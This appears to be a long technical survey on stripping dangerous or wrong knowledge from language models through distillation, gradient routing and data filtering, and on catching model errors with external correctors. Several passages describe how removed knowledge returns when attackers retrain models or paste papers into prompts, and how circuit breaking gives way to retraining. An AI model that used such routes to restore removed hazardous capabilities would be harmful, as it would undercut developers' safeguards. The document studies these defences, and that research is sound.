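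Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model that knew Korean to match the outputs of a model that had never been taught it. Matching those outputs is the best result that any method that trains on outputs can achieve. Yet when they retrained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned one learned it much faster, because its weights still held something useful for Korean that its outputs did not reveal. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the never-taught model. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic.

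### Distilling an unlearned model

Training one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities (the teacher's) is called distillation. Many developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token $y$ after the text $x$, the loss is

$$\sum_y p_T(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y|x)}{p_S(y|x)}.$$

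Suppose a company has fine-tuned its model so that, after "Ruth Amsel was born in the city of", it gives "Lisbon" and 49 other cities a probability of 2% each. Ordinary training on a news page that completes this sentence with "Lisbon" would push a new model towards that answer. In distillation, the new model (the student) is trained to match the probabilities of the fine-tuned model (the teacher). These are spread evenly over 50 cities, so the student does not learn the old answer even if its training text includes the news page. The teacher's weights may still contain traces of "Lisbon", but these don't affect the student's loss unless they affect the teacher's outputs. The student starts from random weights, which contain no such traces.

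The student does copy any trace of the knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs. If unlearning has made "Lisbon" conspicuously less likely than the other cities, the student will reproduce that pattern. Lee and colleagues also found that a poorly unlearned teacher produces a less resistant student. In the arithmetic test, a model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones. With a method that evens out the model's predictions on the forget set, it solved 1.3% of the forbidden problems and 80% of the permitted ones. Distillation helped in both cases, but less after RMU.

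A student that starts from random weights needs about as many training steps as the original model did. To save some of them, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_0 = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_u$ are the unlearned weights and $N$ are random weights like those of a new network. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the student is an entirely new network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 with a random draw of 0.2 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. This setting mostly shrinks the weights, and shrinking them without adding noise ($\beta = 0$) can also work. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material.

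A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but requires more distillation. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much compute. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while perfect filtering needs them for all of it. However, this compute is in addition to the original training run. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher, so the true saving is probably smaller.

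The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model that Google had trained on two trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues were able to distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of that number. With $\alpha = 0.25$, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ it fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. The milder setting slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between slower relearning and accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to too little training, which a large developer could remedy. A developer that plans to distil its model anyway can unlearn first with little extra compute.

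### Routing knowledge to marked weights

Sharded training keeps each record's influence inside one of several separate models. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, pursued a similar separation inside a single network. Their method controls which parts of the network learn from which text. During training, it replaces the output $a$ of a chosen part with

$$\tilde{a} = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a).$$

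The function sg (stop-gradient) returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The formula therefore always equals $a$ and leaves the network's output the same. It only multiplies the gradient that flows back through $a$ by $m$. With $m = 1$ the part learns normally, and with $m = 0$ it receives no gradient through this path.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the learning from selected words in these stories to the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. A few steps of fine-tuning on other stories repaired the damage from the deletion.

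When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out before training gave the most durable removal. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as more text was routed.

When the labels miss part of the forget set, removal can work better than it would if the network learned the missed part in the ordinary way. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates features in the marked neurons that also help predict unlabelled forest stories. Those neurons are active on the unlabelled stories too, so the prediction error on those stories is already small and the other neurons have less to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California"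 to one number in the hidden state, and that number also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

A test with dangerous knowledge gave weaker evidence. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 terms such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94) than on virology texts (1.69). After repair training and brief retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was therefore selective after these steps, but retraining on only two documents is a weak test of whether it lasts. The results also depended heavily on which words, neurons and mask values the researchers chose.

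### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in work with Anthropic. They mark some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer before training starts. A classifier then sorts the training texts, and the update depends on the label:

| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that the text changes |
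|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Marked weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Unmarked weights only | Unmarked weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For a text about the target subject, the computer calculates the gradient for the whole network, then sets the entries for the unmarked weights to zero. The original method blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, which also distorted the updates to earlier layers and let some target text change unmarked weights. The training described in the second row of the table teaches the network to work without the marked weights, so its performance drops less when the developer later sets them to zero.

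This isn't exact unlearning, even with perfect labels, because the marked weights are active while the network trains on unlabelled texts. What they have learned therefore affects the updates to all the other weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured this method's leakage on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked. If a filter had missed the same tokens, the model would have learned from all of them. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish and English have largely different vocabularies, which probably makes them easier to separate than two branches of science.

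Biology was harder to isolate in Wikipedia because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain it. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives each model's performance as a loss of effective compute. A 95% loss means the model does only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute. The last column shows how much biology text was needed to retrain each model to the unfiltered model's level.

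| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The negative figures occur because the filtered models used the freed compute to learn other subjects. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved much more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did.

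The masked model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with only 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. Those 92 million tokens equal about two thirds of all the biology text in the training data, so retraining the masked model was close to teaching it the subject again. It regained some biology knowledge quickly at first, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that masking had removed that part only superficially.

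Masking could also give a developer two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted users and one without the target knowledge for everyone else. This did not work with the default settings, because the model had already lost 85% of its effective compute on biology before the deletion. With looser masking, the loss was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it.

All these models were too small to test for dangerous skills, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Those experiments separate what a model learns in later training, not knowledge from its original training data.

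### Leaving the material out of training

Filtering is the most direct approach, since a model trained on perfectly filtered data is the never-taught model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list that includes words like "pathogen". A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of those in the main training phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

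O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, but found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. They also used a stricter version, which hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no loss of general abilities.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, fine-tunes a model so that harmful text produces hidden states at right angles to the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

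They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since such an attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think finding enough good text to retrain on is the greater obstacle. Such text is easier to find when the knowledge is in published papers, which supplied at least part of the text in this experiment.

They also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. In related work, *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded texts during training to make the model harder to retrain on them.

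A filter does harm both when it misses dangerous documents and when it removes harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes single tokens instead of whole documents, and finds that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, in tests on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

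Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. It is unclear how much of the missing ability this restores, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

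### A filtered model that still hacks

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to release with open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

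The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One reason may be that Moonshot made the cut late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mostly in its later training. If so, the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks from its original training data. Exploiting a flaw also takes general programming skill, which the later training was meant to improve.

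### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a layperson could answer only by reading the right paper's abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with gradient masking. A search tool can supply the missing text automatically, so a model that lacks dangerous knowledge may regain much of its usefulness to an attacker once it has internet access.

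O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the documents without the model, which limits how much the model adds. A provider can also make use of a filtered model's ability to use supplied documents by connecting it to a specialist database for trusted users only. For everyone else, circuit breaking helped by keeping the models from using the abstract. But no combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

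Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

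Filtering and gradient masking both require the developer to choose the target before training. That works for a subject like virology, which a developer can name in advance, but not for Ruth Amsel's birthplace, because she complains only after the model has given the wrong answer. Distillation can start from a finished model, but it takes more than half the compute of a full training run, so it makes sense only for large batches of requests or for a model that the company was going to distil anyway.

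## Detecting a model's errors from outside it

A corrector must estimate how likely an output is to be wrong before it can block or replace that output. It learns to do this from a record of known errors.

### How an error-tracking module works

The module starts as a log. For each request, the operator stores the input, the output and, where possible, the output probabilities and one or more hidden states. Somebody then has to label which outputs were wrong, and can do so from users' complaints, expert checks of a sample, or later events, such as a biopsy that contradicts a diagnosis. Complaints are the cheapest source, but they cover only the errors that users notice. Ruth Amsel knows that "Lisbon" is wrong, but a stranger who asked the same question probably would not.

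Next, the operator trains a small classifier to separate wrong outputs from right ones, using the hidden states, the output probabilities or simple facts about the case. The classifier scores each new output, and the operator chooses a threshold. Outputs on the safe side pass to the user. The operator can block the others, refer them to a person or another model, or replace them. Researchers call withholding an answer that may be wrong "abstention".

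The small classifier should learn from cases that the main model did not train on. A model makes fewer errors on its own training data and is usually more confident there, so its errors there look different from its errors in use. Each classifier also needs its own threshold. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) compares two correctors on the same frozen models and recalibrates for each, because a threshold set for one does not transfer to the other. The choice of corrector changed the gain in accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

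*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) lists several earlier systems of this kind. One, ConfidNet (2019), predicts whether a frozen classifier is right and abstains if it is probably wrong. The paper's own method uses the hidden state of a frozen safety classifier to predict when its verdict is wrong, then flips the verdict. Flipping corrects the error because there are only two possible verdicts. If there were more, the module would need another way to find the right answer.

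### Whether a model can check itself

A separate module would be unnecessary if models could reliably find their own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Tsui put the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in the user's message in one version and at the start of the model's own reply in the other, and the model continued from there. The tasks ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics problems.

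If a model reaches the right answer with probability $p_u$ when the error is the user's and $p_m$ when it is the model's own, the blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{p_m}{p_u}.$$

The blind spot, meaning the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message, averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of identical errors in its own reply. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the errors are the same.

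Most of this blind spot is easy to remove, which weakens the argument it seems to offer for a separate checker. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "however", while in two large datasets written by reasoning models, it contains 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed little or no blind spot.

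An operator can also make a model's claim appear to come from another source. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) moved a wrong claim, word for word, from an agent's reasoning into a message from the user, a tool or the system's memory. On school mathematics problems, the agent rarely corrected the claim explicitly before the move but commonly did so afterwards. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model review its output in a new session, where it reads the output as outside material. Both techniques use the same model and only rearrange the text.

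Tests with planted errors also overstate how much it helps to present an error as a user's instead of the model's own. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made themselves, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to correct many of the others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger model did, and suggests that strong models' errors are deeper and harder to fix.

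A better argument for separation is that recorded errors contain information the model lacks. If every text about Amsel in the training data wrongly gives Lisbon as her birthplace, the model can't detect the mistake by rereading its answer, whatever role it is given, but her complaint supplies the missing fact.

### Error signals in the hidden states

In some cases, a model's hidden states reveal an error just before the model makes it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B three-digit additions such as 327+471. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign and trained one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the last layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time, although the model got half of these sums wrong.

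An error detector can flag a sum whenever the two probes disagree. Most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues tried were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed, but one that placed them around a circle worked well.

The probe for the true sum might have learned to add the two input numbers itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer and could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly. A probe that did its own addition should have succeeded at that layer too, but the true sum became readable only in much later layers. The researchers conclude that the model computes partial, noisy information about the right result and does not always make full use of it.

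The detectors were also 80 to 90% accurate on word problems that the model solved in several steps. A detector trained only on bare sums was about 85% accurate on these problems.

Repairing the errors was much harder than detecting them. In 685 steps from word problems, the detector flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. Sun and colleagues then added a remark that the flagged step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. The best wording repaired 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). A firmer wording repaired 16 and made one of the 22 correct steps wrong. Blocking the flagged steps would have stopped all 178 errors but also 22 correct answers, and a calculator would have repaired every error. Few other kinds of error have such a convenient source of right answers. The main experiments also covered only addition, on one small model, with each step written as an equation in a fixed format.

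### An accept-or-reject corrector with guarantees

Most error detectors have a measured accuracy but no proven guarantee. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector with a proven minimum chance of catching an error. It accepts or rejects the model's answers but supplies none of its own. Gorban, a member of the group, helped develop the first correctors.

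The corrector treats each possible output label separately. Suppose an image classifier labels some pictures "bowl", and the operator has sorted a sample of these answers into right and wrong. A function $h$ turns the hidden state for each picture into one score, which should be higher for right answers. The operator chooses a target $\Delta$, for example 0.9, and sets the threshold at the lowest score with at least 90% of the recorded errors at or below it. If ten recorded errors have scores from 1 to 10, the threshold is 9, and the corrector then rejects "bowl" whenever the score is 9 or less.

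This rule rejects 90% of the recorded errors, but it may reject fewer of the future ones, because the recorded errors are only a sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how misleading the sample can be. With $M$ recorded errors, the share of errors below some score can differ from the true share by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$. If no difference is that large, at least $\Delta - \varepsilon$ of future errors fall at or below the threshold. Multiplying the two quantities and choosing the best $\varepsilon$ gives

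$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{wrong}) \ \ge\ \sup_{0<\varepsilon\le 1}\ \max(\Delta-\varepsilon,\,0)\left(1-2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

With 100 recorded errors and $\Delta = 0.9$, the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.15. The sample is then good enough with a probability of at least 0.978, in which case the corrector catches at least 75% of future errors. The product is 0.73. Other sample sizes give the following values:

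| Recorded errors for the label | Guaranteed chance of catching an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

The guarantee cannot exceed $\Delta$ and approaches it slowly, because it has to hold for every possible distribution of scores. It is nearly useless for a single complaint like Amsel's.

A corrector that rejected everything would catch every error. Tyukin and colleagues therefore also prove a minimum chance of accepting a right answer. If $M_+$ is the number of recorded right answers and $a$ is the share of them at or below the threshold, then

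$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) \ \ge\ 1-\inf_{0<\varepsilon\le 1}\left[\min(1,\,a+\varepsilon)+2e^{-2M_+\varepsilon^2}\right].$$

If a fifth of 1,000 recorded right answers score below the threshold, the corrector accepts at least 74% of right answers. An operator can calculate the guarantee on errors in advance from $\Delta$ and $M$, but the guarantee on right answers depends on how well the scores separate right answers from errors.

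The two guarantees don't give the error rate that users experience, because that rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a corrector catches 84% of errors and accepts 74% of right answers. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the corrector lets through 16 errors and 666 right answers, so 2.3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If 500 are wrong, it lets through 80 errors and 370 right answers, so 18% of the accepted answers are wrong.

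Both guarantees assume that the recorded cases are independent samples from the same distribution as future cases, and that nobody used the recorded cases to build the model or choose $h$. Errors that users happen to report are rarely such a sample. If users turn to new subjects, or an attacker searches for errors unlike the recorded ones, the guarantees no longer apply. The journal version, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (2024), states that the bounds can still apply when only the frequencies of the classes change.

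Tyukin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a neural network had to assign to one of five vessel forms. The network was right on about 42% of 887 test images. With the correctors attached, the system answered for only 157 images, and 108 of those answers (69%) were right. It rejected about 90% of the network's errors, but also about 265 of its right answers, or roughly 70%.

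A high catch rate may not be enough, as the network's most frequent answer shows. The network assigned 569 images to one form and was wrong about 395 of them. The corrector for this form caught 96% of these errors and missed 17, but it accepted only 15 of the 174 right answers. Users would still have seen more wrong answers than right ones.

For two other forms, the correctors missed more errors than the guarantee allows. They let through 7 of 12 errors (58%) and 11 of 15 (73%), compared with limits of 39% and 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers, but if the true miss rate were 46%, 11 or more misses in 15 would happen only about 3% of the time. Another possible cause is that they had too few labelled images to follow their own theorem, and built the scoring functions from the same images they used to set the thresholds.

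The journal version also uses the correctors to moderate the responses of large language models. The method requires a finite list of labels, so anyone applying it to free text must first sort the responses into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

### What abstention costs

Rejected answers create work for someone else, and there can be many of them. Guardrails are classifiers that screen a language model's traffic for security threats. *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimates whether their decisions are correct, so that an operator can accept the most reliable ones and send the rest for review. If the operator tolerated errors in 10% of the accepted decisions, the best estimator could accept only about 36% of the decisions made by one guardrail, Qwen3Guard, and the operator would need another way to decide the rest.

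A model can abstain more often without losing correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) tests a method called ReFrain on new images after fixing its settings. The original model abstained in 21.7% of the cases where it should have. ReFrain raised this to 41.8% with one setting and 66.1% with another, and both settings kept all 836 of the model's correct answers.

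### Replacing a wrong diagnosis

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) went beyond abstention by replacing some of a medical image classifier's answers. They left the classifier unchanged and added two small classifiers that use only its output probabilities. The first predicts whether the diagnosis is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second predicts whether the error is serious, such as a malignant lesion labelled benign, or minor, such as one benign type mistaken for another.

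The system keeps a diagnosis that seems right. It also keeps one that seems wrong in a minor way, because the model's next guess might be worse. If it predicts a serious error, it switches from a benign diagnosis to the most probable malignant one, or vice versa. These steps add less than 2% to the running time.

On 1,512 images of skin lesions, the number of serious errors fell by 34.1%, from 220 to 145. Accuracy across the seven possible diagnoses rose from 79.2% to 83.5%. On images of prostate tissue, serious errors fell by 12.6%, from 191 to 167. The two kinds of serious error changed very differently:

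| Serious error | Skin, before | Skin, after | Prostate, before | Prostate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign labelled malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant labelled benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |

The improvement on skin lesions came entirely from fewer false alarms. The classifier got 97 malignant lesions wrong both before and after, but afterwards it labelled three more of them benign. This contradicts Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's suggestion that the system turned some missed cancers into milder errors. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed melanoma can be fatal, so the 34.1% figure overstates the gain in safety. The prostate result is smaller but more valuable, because the system missed 21 fewer cancers.

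The error detectors were weak, scoring 0.42 for skin and 0.09 for prostate on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The severity classifiers scored 0.70 and 0.84, and they probably stopped many false flags from changing a diagnosis. The detectors were probably weak partly because they learned from the main model's outputs on its own training images.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained the same type of network only to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the original classifier and 90.4% for the full system. Someone who can retrain the model could therefore get most of the improvement without an error detector.

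### Rules that flag errors

An operator may want to know why a module rejected an answer, and a score does not explain this. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2025) uses learned, explicit rules instead. Its base models use GPS tracks to predict whether someone is walking, cycling, driving, or travelling by bus or train. A rule might reject the answer "walk" if the speed is above a limit taken from the training data, or if another classifier gives a different answer.

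For each label, the learning algorithm adds conditions to the rule one at a time, each time picking the one that lets the rule catch the most errors. It stops when any further condition would reject more right answers than the operator allows.

Whether a rule helps depends on three numbers. Let $P$ be the share of the model's "bus" answers that are right, $s$ the share of these answers that the rule rejects, and $c$ the share of rejections that are justified. Among the remaining "bus" answers, the share that is right changes by

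$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,(c + P - 1).$$

Suppose a model answers "bus" 100 times and is right 80 times. If a rule rejects ten of those answers and seven of the ten are wrong, 77 of the remaining 90 are right, which raises the share of right answers from 80% to 85.6%. If only two of the ten were wrong, the share would stay at 80%, so the rule helps only if wrong answers are more common among those it rejects than among all the model's "bus" answers. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) prove necessary and sufficient conditions for such improvements in a probabilistic framework, as well as limits to the approach.

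The rules that Xi and colleagues learned detected errors very well, scoring between 0.875 and 0.984 on three models on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified. A second set of rules assigned new labels to the rejected tracks. At best, this relabeling raised overall accuracy from 74.7% to 76.0%, and it did not improve accuracy on the model whose errors the first rules had detected most reliably.

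The rules helped more when the tracks included kinds of movement that the model had never trained on. Xi and colleagues trained the models without any walking or driving and tested them on all five types. Rules learned from the same incomplete data improved accuracy by 6.4 to 8.5%, although they could not identify the missing types. Adding a fifth of the samples of those types to the data used to learn the rules raised the improvement to 17 to 18%, and accuracy reached 65%. The researchers did this without direct access to the underlying model, so an operator could try it on a model it rents from another company.

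## Linear correctors for individual errors

Most error detectors need many recorded errors. The guarantee from Tyukin and colleagues, for example, holds in any number of dimensions but is close to zero for a single error. In their 2016 paper, Gorban and colleagues argued that one error can be enough if the model's hidden states have many dimensions. Their corrector is a single linear rule. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $z$ and fires when the sum reaches a threshold:

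$$\langle w, z\rangle \ge c.$$

The engineer must choose the weights $w$ and the threshold $c$ so that the rule fires on the known error but not on any case the model handles correctly.

A corrector has to learn quickly and leave existing skills and earlier corrections intact. In 2016, Gorban and colleagues also wanted its parts to generalise, need little computation and be usable by the original system. A linear rule easily meets these last three requirements, because neural networks consist largely of such rules. It is less obvious that a single rule can leave existing skills intact when the recorded cases far outnumber the dimensions.

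### Cutting one point off from a billion

Suppose the hidden states are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. The rule's boundary is a flat surface through the error's point, at right angles to the line from the centre to that point. The surface cuts a cap off the ball, and the rule fires on every state in the cap. The rule is harmless if the cap contains no other recorded state.

In high dimensions, the cap is almost certainly empty, for two reasons. The first is that nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Shrinking a ball to 80% of its radius multiplies its volume by $0.8^n$ in $n$ dimensions, so the outermost fifth of the radius holds 36% of a disc, 49% of a three-dimensional ball and 99.9986% of a 50-dimensional ball. The error's point is therefore probably near the surface, which makes the cap shallow.

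The second reason is that a shallow cap has very little volume. A cap of depth at most $\varepsilon$ fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius $\rho = \sqrt{1-(1-\varepsilon)^2}$. For $\varepsilon = 1/5$ this radius is $3/5$, so in $n$ dimensions the cap holds at most $0.6^n/2$ of the full ball's volume. This bound is 18% in two dimensions and about four trillionths in 50.

The stochastic separation theorem combines the two. If the error and $M$ other states are independent random points in the ball, the rule separates the error from all the others with a probability of at least

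$$\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^n\right)^M.$$

The first factor is the probability that the error lies in the outer layer, and the second is a lower bound on the probability that all the other points lie outside the cap. The bound holds for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so one can choose the value that gives the best result. With 50 dimensions, $\varepsilon = 1/5$, $\rho = 3/5$ and a billion other points, the factors are 0.99999 and 0.99597, and their product is about 0.996. Each additional dimension allows two thirds more points at almost the same probability, so ten more dimensions allow about 165 times as many.

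An operator does not know in advance which states will be errors, so it helps if every recorded state is separable from all the rest. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) showed that this holds with a probability above 99% for 2.7 million random points in 100 dimensions.

They also considered a pair of perpendicular rules, where the corrector acts only if both fire. With 70 million billion points in 100 dimensions, a cap of the size they used could contain about 31 other points on average, so a single rule would almost certainly fire on some of them. A second rule can exclude up to 99 such points, and the probability that the pair fails is below five in a billion.

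None of this works in a space with few dimensions, where caps are large and many points lie deep inside the ball. In 2016, Gorban and colleagues drew 10,000 random points at a time from a cube and from a normal distribution and counted how many the simple rule could separate from all the others. The table compares the median shares with the theorem's guarantee for a ball:

| Dimensions | Guarantee, ball | Measured, cube | Measured, normal distribution |
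|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

### Fisher's discriminant and whitening

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so they resemble a stretched ellipsoid more than a ball. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, both zero on average, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the error is at $(10, 3)$. The simple rule uses the error's coordinates as weights and has a threshold of $10^2 + 3^2 = 109$. A correct case at $(12, 0)$ scores $10 \times 12 = 120$, so the rule wrongly fires on it. The first number dominates the sum, although only the second is unusual in the error.

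Whitening removes this distortion by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. Here, that only requires dividing each number by its standard deviation. The error moves to $(1, 3)$, the threshold becomes 10, and the correct case scores 1.2. Whitening turns an ellipsoid into a ball and keeps flat surfaces flat, so the theorem applies again.

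Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936, does the same in one formula. For an error $y$ and recorded states with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, the weights and threshold are

$$w = C^{-1}(y - \mu), \qquad c = \langle w, y\rangle.$$

ROME, the method for editing single facts, uses an inverse matrix in much the same way to protect other facts. The engineer computes $C^{-1}$ once, and each new error then takes one multiplication. Support vector machines (SVMs) search for a separating surface step by step. They can separate some sets of errors that Fisher's formula cannot, but they take longer to train.

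The recipe in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* by Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) also includes a step before whitening, in which the engineer drops the directions where the recorded states hardly vary. Dividing by a standard deviation close to zero would magnify noise, and if the states do not vary at all in some direction, $C^{-1}$ doesn't exist.

### Removing false alarms from a pedestrian detector

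Gorban and colleagues tested their 2016 method on VGG-11, a standard image network, which they trained on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 other pictures. The correctors took as input 4,096 numbers from one of the network's last layers. They acted only when the network classified a picture as a pedestrian, so they could remove false alarms but not find pedestrians the network missed.

The first test used the simple rule without whitening. In each of 25 trials, the researchers built a rule from one false alarm and applied it to the 114,000 pedestrian pictures. The rule always removed the false alarm, but on average it kept only 97.9% of the true detections and lost about 2,400.

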